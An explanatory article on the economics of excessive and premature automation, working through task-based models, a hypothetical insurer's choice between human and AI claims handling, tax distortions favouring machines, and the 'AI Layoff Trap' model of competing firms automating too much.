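# Excessive automation by firms and the limits on premature delegation to AI

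## What it means to automate too much or too early

Automation here means giving a machine or software a task that a person did before. It is excessive when it extends to tasks that are not worth the full cost of automating. That cost can fall on the firm that buys the machine, or on workers, customers and other firms, so anyone who claims that a company has automated too much needs to say for whom. Automation is premature when it would be worthwhile later but loses value now, because the system is not yet good enough or the firm is not ready for it.

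Economists developed most of the theory with robots, machine tools and office software in mind. AI complicates it because a firm can give an AI system the authority to make a decision as well as the work of preparing it.

### The marginal task

Economists usually model automation by breaking production into tasks. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) gives the example of making a car, which involves designing it, procuring the parts, and assembling and welding them. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces the approach to a 1998 growth model by Joseph Zeira and a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued that computers replace people in routine work that programmers can write out as step-by-step instructions.

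*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) orders tasks from 0 to 1 by how productive workers are at them relative to machines, so machines have their greatest advantage near 0 and workers near 1. Firms use whichever is cheaper for each task, so machines do every task below some threshold, θ, and people do every task above it. The task at θ is the marginal task, where a firm is indifferent between a machine and a worker.

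Restrepo's formula for the saving from automating a single task is very close to ln(w/ψ_L) − ln(1/(ψ_K·q)), where w is the wage, ψ_L and ψ_K are the productivity of the worker and the machine at that task, and q is higher when the machine is cheaper to produce. This is the percentage gap between the cost of the task with a worker and its cost with a machine. At the marginal task the two costs are equal, so the saving is zero.

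The firm has little at stake near that point. Suppose, for illustration, that automation saves $2.97 on the best-suited task, three cents less on the next, and so on down to nothing on the hundredth. Automating all hundred saves $148.50. If the pattern continues and the firm automates ten more tasks, it loses only $1.65 on them. Yet automating those ten displaces people just as fully as automating the first ten did. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that when a group of US workers lost 10% of its tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell 8.2%.

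Automation that displaces workers while lowering costs only slightly is called so-so automation. Self-checkout is the usual example. An MIT task force, quoted in an article from the think tank Brookings, reasoned that the kiosks probably raise productivity somewhat, since shops would otherwise have kept their cashiers, but that they displace a lot of work relative to the productivity they add. They also shift the cashier's job to customers, who are less skilled at it. The shop saves a wage and doesn't pay customers for their time, so its saving is larger than the saving to everyone combined. This fits Daron Acemoglu's view, reported by MIT News, that such tools are good for corporate profits but of minor importance for productivity.

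Automation can be "so-so" without being excessive. In the 2020 tax paper, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when wages and the price of capital reflect what labour and capital are worth to society, firms stop automating at exactly the right task. Automating that marginal task saves nothing, but moving it back to people would gain nothing either. Automation is excessive only if something distorts these prices, such as a tax system that favours machines over workers.

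The near-zero saving also depends on firms being free to automate as much as they want. The same paper notes in a footnote that if the available technology limits how much firms automate, the last task automated can still bring a large gain, and the argument for restraint may then fail. This matters for AI because when a new model first makes a task feasible, the firm may have wanted to automate it for years, and nothing in the theory implies that the saving will be small.

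### One claims office, three mistakes

The hypothetical figures below make it easier to distinguish the ways automation can go wrong. The comparison follows the approach of *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which assigns a task to a person or an AI according to cost and risk.

An insurer's claims office can pay $6 per case for a person who makes errors in 2% of cases, or $1 per case for an AI system that makes errors in 4%. Each error costs the insurer $100 in rework and lost business. Including errors, the average case costs $6 + $2 = $8 with a person and $1 + $4 = $5 with the AI. Based on its own costs, the insurer is right to automate, and it does.

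Now suppose that each error also costs people outside the firm $150, and that the worker's time is worth $5 to society rather than the $6 the insurer pays (perhaps because of payroll tax, or because the worker would otherwise be unemployed for a while). An error now costs $250 in total. Using the person costs society $5 + $5 = $10, and using the AI costs $1 + $10 = $11. The harm to outsiders accounts for most of the reversal. On its own, it would make both options cost $11, and the lower social cost of the worker's time makes the person $1 cheaper. Economists call such a harm an externality, a cost of the firm's decision that falls on others and that the firm does not count. Externalities need not come from errors. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the externality is the spending that other firms lose when workers are laid off.

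A different problem arises if the AI's true error rate on this office's cases is 8%. Each case then costs the insurer $1 + $8 = $9 with automation, compared with $8 without it, so automating loses a dollar per case. A firm can make this mistake in good faith if it tests the system on easier cases than its customers send. If the error rate will fall to 4% next year, automation will be worthwhile then, but the insurer has adopted it too early. It loses a dollar per case for a year and could have had the later saving anyway by waiting.

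| Whose cost | AI error rate | With a person | With the AI | Verdict on automating now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | 4% | $8 | $5 | Pays the firm |
| Society's | 4% | $10 | $11 | Excessive for society |
| The firm's | 8% | $8 | $9 | Excessive for the firm |
| The firm's | 8% now, 4% next year | $8 | $9 now, $5 next year | Premature |

Using the AI is profitable for the insurer at any error rate below 7%, but it benefits society only below 3.6%. Between those two break-even points, the insurer profits while society as a whole loses. Better testing would save the insurer with the 8% system from a loss. It would not prevent the social loss from the 4% system, because that system's owner can know all these figures and still profit.

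### Doing the task and making the decision

So far the AI has replaced the person completely. If it instead prepared each case and a person approved the result, the insurer would have automated the task without delegating the decision. Delegation means giving the AI the authority to decide, so that its output takes effect without a person's separate judgment. Engineers have long treated this as a matter of degree. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) applies the ten-level scale of Raja Parasuraman and colleagues to AI. At level 4 the system makes a suggestion that the user accepts or declines, and at level 10 it acts alone. One product can operate at different levels for different steps of the same job.

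Suppose a reviewer's time costs $2 per case and the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors. The insurer pays $1 + $2 + $2 = $5, the same as with no reviewer. But the cost to society drops to about $7.70, compared with $10 for the person working alone and $11 for the unreviewed AI. In this example, the work is well worth automating, and the only excess is in letting the AI do it without review. The insurer has no reason of its own to prefer the better arrangement, and if reviewers catch slightly fewer than half of the errors, it will save money by dropping the reviewers.

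A firm could also review only some of the cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost of letting a share a of an AI agent's actions go ahead unreviewed. The expected cost per action is c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa), where c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the firm should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they do spread and h is below c, the best share is a = (c − h)/(2βh), as long as this is below 1. With a $5 review, $4 of expected harm and β = 1.5, the firm should let only about 8% of actions through unreviewed, even though reviewing an isolated action costs more than the harm it prevents. The formula is conceptual, has no data behind it, and assumes that review catches everything.

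It matters which cases go unreviewed, as well as how many. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the best rule is to delegate a task only if the AI's error on that kind of task is low enough. An average error rate of 4% could mean 1% on three quarters of claims and 13% on the rest. If people make errors in 2% of both kinds, the insurer does best to delegate the easy claims and keep the hard ones, at an average cost of $3.50, compared with $5 for delegating everything. Society gains too, but the insurer has to know which claims are which. A firm that delegates only where it has strong evidence of safety will delegate less and learn more slowly where the AI is good.

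Firms can also buy a more accurate system, up to a point. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds that in computer vision the last gains in accuracy are disproportionately expensive. In the claims office, cutting errors from 4% to 3% saves the insurer a dollar a case, and may well cost more than that. The paper's model covers 420 visual tasks across 263 US occupations. It implies that when each firm develops its own system, only about 11% of the pay for those tasks is worth automating, mostly in part. The share rises sharply when one provider can spread its costs over the whole economy. Many firms now rent general-purpose models, so the 11% is better evidence of how costs rise with accuracy than of how much firms should automate today.

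### What waiting is worth

In the premature case above, the insurer knew that the system would improve. Usually a firm knows neither how good the AI is on its own cases nor how fast it will get better. This would hardly matter if the firm could automate and then go back to people for free when the results were poor. In practice it has to recruit and train again, and *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) includes a fixed cost of switching in its model of firms' choices between people and automation. That cost may grow with time. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reviews research, going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", on how people who rely on a dependable machine lose the skill they need when it fails.

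Suppose the claims office handles 10,000 cases a year and thinks the AI's error rate is equally likely to be 4% or 8%. The AI's expected cost is $7 a case, against $8 for staff, so automating at once would save an expected $10,000 in the first year. But there is an even chance that the rate proves to be 8% and the insurer has to pay to bring people back. If the insurer could learn the true rate within a year while keeping its staff, waiting would forgo the $10,000 but avoid that risk. Leaving interest aside, waiting is better whenever reversal would cost more than $20,000.

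This is a small example of a general result about investments that are expensive for a firm to reverse. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) showed that a firm should invest only when waiting would cost it more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derived a formula for the value of being able to wait and found that it can be large. The familiar rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs omits this value.

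*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies buying AI. (Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI.) A firm in the model can deploy now, wait, or run a pilot, which costs money and earns nothing at first but builds skills for later use. The best choice depends mostly on how much of the AI's future improvement an early system can absorb without a second costly installation. If the frontier error rate falls from 8% to 4% but the insurer's installed system captures only a quarter of the improvement, the system's error rate falls to 7% and the insurer only breaks even. Leaving aside what the firm learns from experience, faster progress favours waiting over deploying whenever the chance that adoption will be profitable later exceeds the share of progress that today's system would capture. In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, the technology is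 due to improve by 80%. If the system captures a fifth of that improvement, deploying loses money and a pilot is the best option. If it captures four fifths, the firm should deploy at once.

So rapid progress alone is not a reason to wait. Tewari notes that early deployment can be the right choice when it brings a large immediate saving or when rivals would otherwise take the market. Uncertainty does not always favour delay either. Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes (2015), in *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes*, found that firms adopt sooner when they are less sure how soon the pace of innovation will change. And a firm that waits without running a pilot or watching another firm's may learn nothing from the delay.

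### Automating too little

Firms can also make the opposite mistakes, automating too little or too late. If the AI's error rate were 2%, the same as the person's, using the AI would cost the insurer $3 per claim instead of $8, and society $6 instead of $10. An insurer that kept people on out of habit, or for fear of one embarrassing failure, would waste $4 of society's resources on every claim.

Externalities can also lead firms to automate too little. Suppose an AI system costs $7.25 a case and makes errors in only 1% of cases. Including its own losses from errors, the insurer would spend $8.25 a case with the AI and $8 with the person, so it keeps the person. Society would be better off with the AI, because adding the $150 of harm that each error does to outsiders brings the total to $9.75 a case with the AI and $10 with the person. The same $150 led to too much automation in the earlier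 example because the AI made more errors than the person, whereas here the person makes more.

Keeping a human reviewer can also be a mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as new evidence when it largely repeats what they already know, so they count the same information twice. Above a certain level of AI capability, the AI alone makes better decisions than a person using it. Because this result comes entirely from the double-counting, training or a better interface would raise that level. Without such changes, an insurer that pays $2 a case for human sign-off may get worse decisions than it would from the AI alone.

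## Models in which taxes favour machines over workers

In the claims office, the insurer paid $6 for worker time that was worth $5 to society. Payroll and income taxes create such a gap for almost every employee, while a machine that does the same work usually bears much less tax. In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether this difference leads US firms to automate more than is good for society, and by how much.

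### What a worker and a machine really cost

The model adds households to the ordered tasks described earlier. Households decide how much to work and save, their savings pay for the machines, and the government taxes income from both work and savings to cover a fixed budget. The model also includes a labour-market wedge, the percentage by which a worker's pay exceeds the least that person would have accepted to do the job. This gap can arise because workers bargain, or because employers offer more to keep staff motivated. Employers then create fewer jobs than would be worthwhile for society. The model uses a wedge of 15%, based on estimates of how much people's earnings permanently fall after they lose a job, most of which lie between 5% and 25%.

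Suppose that, at the marginal task, a firm is indifferent between spending $100 on labour and $100 on a machine. At an effective tax rate of 25.5%, the worker receives $74.50, and with a 15% wedge would have accepted about $63. Only that $63 reflects something given up, the worker's time. If tax takes 10% of the return on capital, it accounts for at most $10 of the machine's cost, so the machine uses at least $90 of resources. Society would therefore save at least about $27 by using the worker.

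That arithmetic assumes the worker would otherwise have no job and nobody buys the machine for another purpose. In the full model, wages and interest rates adjust, and the gain depends on how readily people supply more labour or capital when the reward for it rises.

Shifting a few tasks back to people costs very little. In the earlier example of a hundred tasks, handing back the last ten would forgo $1.35 of savings, and handing back the last twenty would forgo $5.70. The benefit from employment is roughly the same for each task, so doubling the number of tasks handed back roughly doubles the benefit and quadruples the cost. Economists call the cost "second-order" and the benefit "first-order". When taxes on labour are too high relative to taxes on capital, a small enough reduction in automation therefore always raises welfare, though a large one may not.

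### Why the best taxes leave automation alone

The obvious remedy is to correct the taxes themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues derive the best rates for capital (τ_k) and labour (τ_l):

τ_k/(1 − τ_k) = m/ε_k

τ_l/(1 − τ_l) = m/ε_l − ρ(1 − m)

Here ρ is the labour-market wedge, and m is higher when the government needs revenue more urgently. The elasticities ε_k and ε_l measure how strongly the supplies of capital and labour respond to their after-tax returns. If ε_k is 0.65, households supply 0.65% more capital when the share of the return they keep after tax rises by 1%. Under the formulas, the tax is lower on whichever of the two people would withdraw more readily, and the labour tax is reduced further to make up for the jobs lost to the wedge.

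The paper uses elasticities of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour, and its results imply that m is about 0.236. With these values, the formulas give a capital tax of 26.65% and a labour tax of 18.22%. Without the wedge, and with m unchanged, the labour tax would be about 25%, close to the actual rate. The case for cutting the labour tax therefore depends largely on the claim that the labour market provides too few jobs.

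These rates remove the distortion in prices, so firms choose the right task at which to stop automating, and the government has no reason to interfere.

Compared with the US tax system of the 2010s, the optimal tax rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. Welfare, measured as the equivalent increase in household consumption, would rise by only 0.38%. It would rise much less than employment because the additional workers give up time they value and the higher capital tax shrinks the capital stock by about 7%.

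### Taxing automation and taxing capital

Governments may be unable to set the best tax rates because they need the revenue from payroll taxes or fear that investors will move money abroad if capital taxes rise. In either case, Acemoglu and colleagues show that the government should hold automation below the level firms would choose.

A higher capital tax is a poor way to reduce excessive automation because it raises the cost of every machine, including those used for tasks that machines do far better than people. Firms would then invest less in machines for those tasks, which would lower output and therefore demand for workers in the remaining tasks. An automation tax applies only to machines in tasks near the margin, where people still have an advantage once the true cost of their time is counted. The best policy may combine an automation tax with a lower capital tax, or even a capital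 subsidy.

| Policy | Capital tax | Labour tax | Automation tax | Employment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system in the 2010s | 10% | 25.5% | None | – | – |
| Optimal taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | None | +4.02% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.90% | +1.59% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax and lower labour tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +0.18% |

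With an automation tax of 10.15%, a firm automates a marginal task only if this cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15%. The tax lowers net output by only 0.10%, as the theory predicts for tasks on which machines save little.

In the paper's simulations of past reforms, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government $162,851 in revenue for each additional job, partly because they encouraged automation. A cut in labour taxes with the same total cost would have created jobs at $45,954 each. These figures are outputs of the model; later evidence addresses the measured effects of tax breaks for equipment.

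The model so far takes the available technology as fixed. In an extension, inventors choose whether to develop tools that automate tasks or tools that create new tasks for people. If past taxes have pushed research too far towards automation, the government should temporarily subsidise research into tools that create new tasks, because correcting the taxes alone is not enough.

### US tax rates since the 2025 act

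The 25.5% rate on labour combines a 15.3% payroll tax, an average income tax of about 10%, and an allowance for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at less than their cost. Counting the welfare payments people lose when they find work raises the rate to 33.5%. At that rate, moving to optimal taxes would raise employment by 6.07% and welfare by 0.81%.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous depreciation rules account for about half of the fall up to the 2010s. The 2017 reform temporarily introduced the most generous rule, 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a firm deduct the full price of equipment in the year it buys it. The share deductible in the first year had dropped to 40% by 2025 and was due to reach zero in 2027, but a tax act of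 July 2025 restored the full deduction permanently.

The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how the act changed the tax rate on a new investment that is only just worth making. For corporations that finance investment with a typical mix of shares and debt, the rate fell from 10.8% to 3.3% on equipment and from 20.2% to 1.8% on ready-made software. Investments financed entirely by debt receive a subsidy, with tax rates of −21.2% on equipment and −23.3% on software, because the firm deducts the interest as well as the purchase price. Brosy's brief for the Tax Policy Center, a US research group, reports a similar overall change in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, with an average fall of 6 percentage points for corporations.

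When a firm can deduct the full price of a machine immediately, the corporate tax does not change its percentage return on the machine, because the government bears the same share of the cost as it takes of the earnings. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, a firm that spends $100 on a machine saves $21 in tax at once, so the machine costs it $79. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns, and the firm keeps 79%. Shareholders still owe tax on their dividends and capital gains.

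The effective tax rate can fall a lot while the price of automation falls only a little. At 4% interest, deducting $100 at once instead of in five equal yearly instalments is worth only about $1.55 to a firm that pays 21% tax. The effective rate falls much more because it measures tax as a share of the return, which is small compared with the price. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 changes reduced the overall cost of using business capital by 2.3% and would raise investment by about 1.4%.

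The act changed labour taxes too. The Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) attributes most of the act's expected increase in labour supply to tax changes, notably lower marginal rates on earnings. The 25.5% figure is therefore somewhat out of date. But income tax made up only about 10 percentage points of it, so cutting income tax could not have closed the gap with capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) starts from a similar gap in the European Union.

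### AI that a firm rents

Most of these calculations concern equipment and software that a firm buys. An insurer that uses AI will often subscribe to it rather than buy it. US firms generally deduct subscription fees in full as they incur them, just as they deduct wages, so $100 spent on either costs the insurer $79 after corporate tax. Bonus depreciation therefore gives the insurer no direct reason to prefer rented AI to an employee.

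The remaining gap comes from the taxes on the worker's pay. Suppose an insurer spends $100, including taxes, on work by a claims handler that an AI could do for $90, and the AI provider spends the whole fee on chips and electricity that bear almost no tax. The insurer saves $10 by switching. The handler received $74.50 after tax, so society now uses $90 of resources for work that a person would have done for $74.50 or less. On these figures, the efficiency argument applies to rented AI and does not depend on depreciation rules.

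The argument is weaker if the fee covers other things. Part of the fee may pay the provider's engineers, whose wages are taxed in the same way as the claims handler's. Another part may be profit, which is not a use of resources. If the provider charges $90 for a service that costs it $60, replacing the handler is good for society, and the high price may even lead firms to automate too little.

Bonus depreciation can still benefit the insurer indirectly, because the provider deducts the cost of its servers immediately. The tax code treats research more favourably than equipment, with corporate research facing an estimated effective tax rate of −47.2% after the 2025 act, and some AI model development may qualify. Competition among providers determines how much of this support reaches customers as lower prices. Ending bonus depreciation would thus only indirectly affect firms that rent AI, whereas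 a lower payroll tax would immediately make their employees cheaper.

It is also less certain that restraint would cost little with AI, because an automation tax could stop firms from automating a newly feasible task where the savings would be large.

According to Sharfuddin (2025), writing for the Mercatus Center, a US think tank, a firm can immediately deduct the cost of a robot or an AI server but faces complicated restrictions on deducting the cost of retraining workers. This disadvantage does not apply to all training. The Congressional Research Service treats firm-specific training as immediately deductible and gives it the same 1.8% rate as software.

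### The dispute over capital taxes

Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, published by the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, argues that letting firms deduct the cost of machines immediately only gives machines the same tax treatment as wages. This is correct for the firm's own tax bill, but it leaves out the taxes on the worker's pay.

Watson also cites the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that capital was taxed more heavily than labour over the twentieth century and only slightly less in 2018. Their figures are average rates, which include tax on profits far above what investors need to break even. A firm earns no such profit on its marginal task, so the marginal rate is the relevant one when it decides whether to automate that task. Watson argues that letting firms deduct an investment's cost immediately cuts the marginal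 rate to zero for investments that break even, which supports the claim that taxes favour machines at the margin.

Watson points out that many economists think the best tax on capital is zero, because investment eventually raises wages. Taxing machines far less than workers can be right if people save much less when the government taxes their returns. Firms would then be choosing the right tasks to automate despite the unequal rates. The estimate of excessive automation therefore depends heavily on ε_k, the elasticity of capital supply.

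Economists who discussed the paper at Brookings thought that an elasticity of 0.65 was too low. Robert Hall said that with an infinite elasticity the best capital tax would be about 10% rather than 27%. Eric Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14, based on firms' response to an early round of bonus depreciation, and Lawrence Katz worried that capital moves easily between countries. Acemoglu replied that capital may be very elastic for a single firm but not for the whole economy. He said that the best studies put the figure near 0.7, though the evidence is noisy. Pascual Restrepo added that the gains remain at higher elasticities.

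The formulas above leave much room for disagreement. Under the model's other assumptions, the tax rates of the 2010s would have been optimal if the elasticity of capital supply were about 2.8. With capital taxed at 5%, as after 2017, the elasticity would have to be about 6. Lower capital taxes therefore need a higher elasticity to justify them, but the upper end of Zwick's range would still be high enough to justify the 5% rate.

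The labour-market wedge is also open to question. Katz noted that US workers have lost bargaining power, which would make the wedge smaller. Removing it entirely lowers the break-even elasticity for the 2010s only from 2.8 to about 2.2, so a smaller wedge mainly shrinks the gains from reform rather than reversing them. Zwick objected that the baseline model has no comparable friction in capital markets, although lenders often refuse to finance good investments. Adding a capital wedge of 15% cuts the gains in employment and welfare by about half.

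The discussants were most sceptical about collecting an automation tax. Katz observed that tax offices can tell software from buildings, but not software that helps a worker from software that replaces one. Zwick described consultants who already help companies relabel parts of new buildings as equipment to claim bonus depreciation. AI makes helping and replacing workers harder to tell apart, since the same subscription can help one claims handler and replace another. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that lawmakers would have to define what counts as AI and decide whether to tax its developer, its user or the owner of the data centre. *The AI Layoff Trap*, which proposes an automation tax to correct the loss of demand that layoffs impose on rival firms, suggests that records of AI purchases may make automation easier to observe. Those records would show what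 a firm bought, but not necessarily which tasks the AI took over from people.

Acemoglu accepted that the practicality of the tax needed more thought. If it proves unworkable, he suggests reducing the subsidies to capital and cutting payroll taxes instead, which does not require anyone to identify the marginal task.

### Taxing robots to redistribute income

Economists have also proposed robot taxes to help people whom automation makes worse off. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues treats all households as one, so an automation tax can raise total welfare but cannot make incomes more equal. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), and Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018), study taxes that redistribute income. A government might accept lower output for a fairer distribution. Unlike the efficiency argument, this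 one can justify taxing a highly productive robot if it harms poorer workers and the government has no better way to compensate them.

The two arguments also differ on how long the tax should last. According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best robot tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new workers choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. An automation tax designed to offset excessive labour taxes would remain useful for as long as labour taxes stayed excessive.

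AI may change which workers need help. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual work, which could happen soon. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* reports that Henrik Kleven and Owen Zidar argue for responding to automation with more progressive taxes on earnings rather than taxes on machines.

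The effect of taxing machines also depends on how the government uses the revenue. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a capital tax that covers robots and computing power reduces inequality in the short run if the government pays the revenue out equally to everyone. It reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidises labour, and increases it if the revenue subsidises AI. According to the efficiency argument, however, a labour subsidy is one of the best uses of the revenue because it makes workers cheaper to employ.

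## Models in which competing firms automate too much

Even when taxes are neutral, firms may automate too much if each ignores what its layoffs cost other businesses. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model how much this matters when the cost is lost spending by laid-off workers.

### The AI Layoff Trap

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each begins with one worker per task and chooses what share of its tasks, α, to automate. A task costs the wage w when a worker does it and c when AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so the firm also pays an integration cost of kα²/2 per original worker. Automating the next task therefore costs an extra kα, which rises faster with α when k is higher.

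Sales depend on wages because workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. Workers who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their old wage w through new work, benefits or other income. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits on the product.

The firms charge the same price and split the industry's revenue equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only ℓ/N in sales. Per original worker, its profit changes by

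sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2

where α is its own share of automated tasks and ᾱ is the industry average, which includes the firm itself. The firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task, s, equals the sales it loses, ℓ/N, plus the integration cost, kα. It stops at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both formulas give a share between 0 and 1.

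Suppose there are ten firms, the wage is 1 per task, AI costs 0.3 per task, workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of lost wages, and k is 1. Then s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. Automating a task reduces a firm's own sales by only 0.035, so each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5% of its tasks. If the firms acted together, they would automate 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%, and each would gain 0.061 per original worker compared with no automation, instead of 0.012 at 66.5%. Workers' average income, including what displaced workers recover, falls by about 47% when firms automate 66.5% of tasks and would fall by about 25% if they automated 35%.

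### Why firms do not hold back

All ten firms can know these figures and still automate 66.5% of their tasks. If nine do so and the tenth keeps all its workers, the tenth loses 0.209 per worker, because its sales shrink and its costs don't. If it automates 66.5% too, it gains 0.012 instead. If the other nine kept to 35%, a firm that went to 66.5% would raise its own gain from 0.061 to 0.111. Rivals' choices affect how much a firm earns, but automating 66.5% always earns it the most. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, and foresight or discussion doesn't change it.

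Firms can even end up poorer than they were before AI. Suppose there is no integration cost and AI costs 0.8 per task, so automating a task saves 0.2. Each firm automates everything, because its own automation loses it only 0.035 in sales per task. But when every firm does this, each loses 0.35 in sales per worker replaced and ends up 0.15 worse off. So-so automation does the most harm here because the savings are too small to make up for the lost sales.

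More competition makes the problem worse. With the original figures:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per original worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales, so it chooses the joint optimum. Falling wages narrow the gap but don't close it. If layoffs pushed the wage down to 0.8, AI would save less per task, and the gap would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 25.2. According to the paper, wages low enough to close the gap would be little more than the cost of the machines.

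The effect of better AI depends on what improves. When AI becomes cheaper, the level of automation that firms choose and the joint optimum rise equally, so the gap between them stays the same. When AI produces more per task, the gap widens. A firm with more to sell takes customers from its rivals, which gives it another reason to automate, but if all firms do the same, none gains customers. Suppose each automated task yields 10% more output than a worker did, and buyers from outside the workforce spend 1 per original worker on the product. The firms then automate about 77% of their tasks, and each earns less than it did before anyone automated. Customers do get more goods for their money, and the paper acknowledges that its measure of welfare understates this benefit.

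### Which policies change a firm's choice

*The AI Layoff Trap* tests six policies against the joint optimum. Its formulas give these results for the ten firms in the example:

| Policy | Firms automate | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles recovered wages to 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 63.6% | 35% |
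| Agreement among five of the ten firms | 52.5% (members), 66.5% (others) | 35% |
| Automation tax of 0.315 per task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm chooses, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. When a firm shares profits with its workers, they spend some of the money in the industry, but mostly at rival firms. An agreement among firms to limit automation fails because each firm earns more by breaking it, and the others cannot easily check how much that firm has automated.

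Retraining instead reduces the spending lost with each job, so the level of automation that is best for the firms collectively rises towards the level they already choose. If displaced workers recovered their full wages, the two levels would be the same. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each firm would receive only a small part of the extra spending.

The automation tax charges each firm for the 0.315 in sales that its rivals lose. In this example, it would more than double the cost of using AI, whereas the model of biased taxes implied an automation tax of about 10%. A subsidy of 0.315 for every task that people keep doing would have the same effect on the firm's choice, but the government would have to fund the subsidy instead of collecting a tax.

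The paper's abstract in March 2026 said that "only" an automation tax could eliminate the excess. A later version, quoted in *marx keynes and ai*, an essay in the political newsletter Unpopular Front, drops the word "only". The weaker wording is easier to defend, since full wage replacement or an equivalent subsidy would also work in the model. The essay criticises the tax from the left as too mild. It argues that if competition forces firms to damage the economy they depend on, society should coordinate investment directly. It also cites the economist James Crotty, who held that firms often invest in a technology they doubt because they fear that rivals will do so first. The model assumes that firms know how much AI will save them, so investment driven by this fear would add to the excess.

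### Who gains when prices fall

The joint optimum in this model is what a cartel would choose. Output is fixed in the basic version, so when workers spend less, the firms sell the same quantity at a lower price. At 66.5% automation, the firms' costs fall by 0.244 per unit and the price falls by 0.233. The firms keep the difference of 0.012, and their customers get the rest. The joint optimum includes the firms' loss from the lower price but not their customers' gain. If it included both, the best share to automate would be 70%, where the next task costs the same with AI as with a worker. The ten firms automate slightly less than that.

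This calculation treats the whole wage as a cost to society, which is correct only if a displaced worker goes on to do something equally valuable. Suppose instead that the 30% of wages recovered all comes from new work and the rest of the worker's time produces nothing. Automating a task then adds 0.3 of output elsewhere but uses 0.3 of resources on AI. Society gains nothing even before the integration cost, so the best amount of automation is zero.

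| Whose gains count | Best share to automate |
|---|---|
| Firms | 35% |
| Firms and customers | 70% |
| Firms, customers and workers | 0% |

So the ten firms may well be automating too much for society, but because displaced workers stay idle, not because of lost sales. A monopolist that laid people off would cause the same waste. This is close to the argument about the labour-market wedge, in which the economy already provides too few jobs. It also means that the paper's comparison of policies is narrower than it seems, because it covers only how to maximise the industry's profits.

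The size of the gap also depends heavily on λ. A λ of 0.5 makes sense only if the "industry" is a large part of the whole consumer economy. Claims handlers, for example, do not spend half their pay on insurance. If they spend 2%, insurers in the example would automate 69.9% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 68.6%, and the gap almost disappears.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true of the workers' spending, but the wages a firm saves go to its owners, to its customers through lower prices, or to the companies that supply the AI. They do consider owners who buy the industry's product. If owners spent a quarter of their income on it, the ten firms would still automate 65.5% of tasks. Money that owners spend or invest in other industries doesn't help this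 one, but it does support sales and jobs there.

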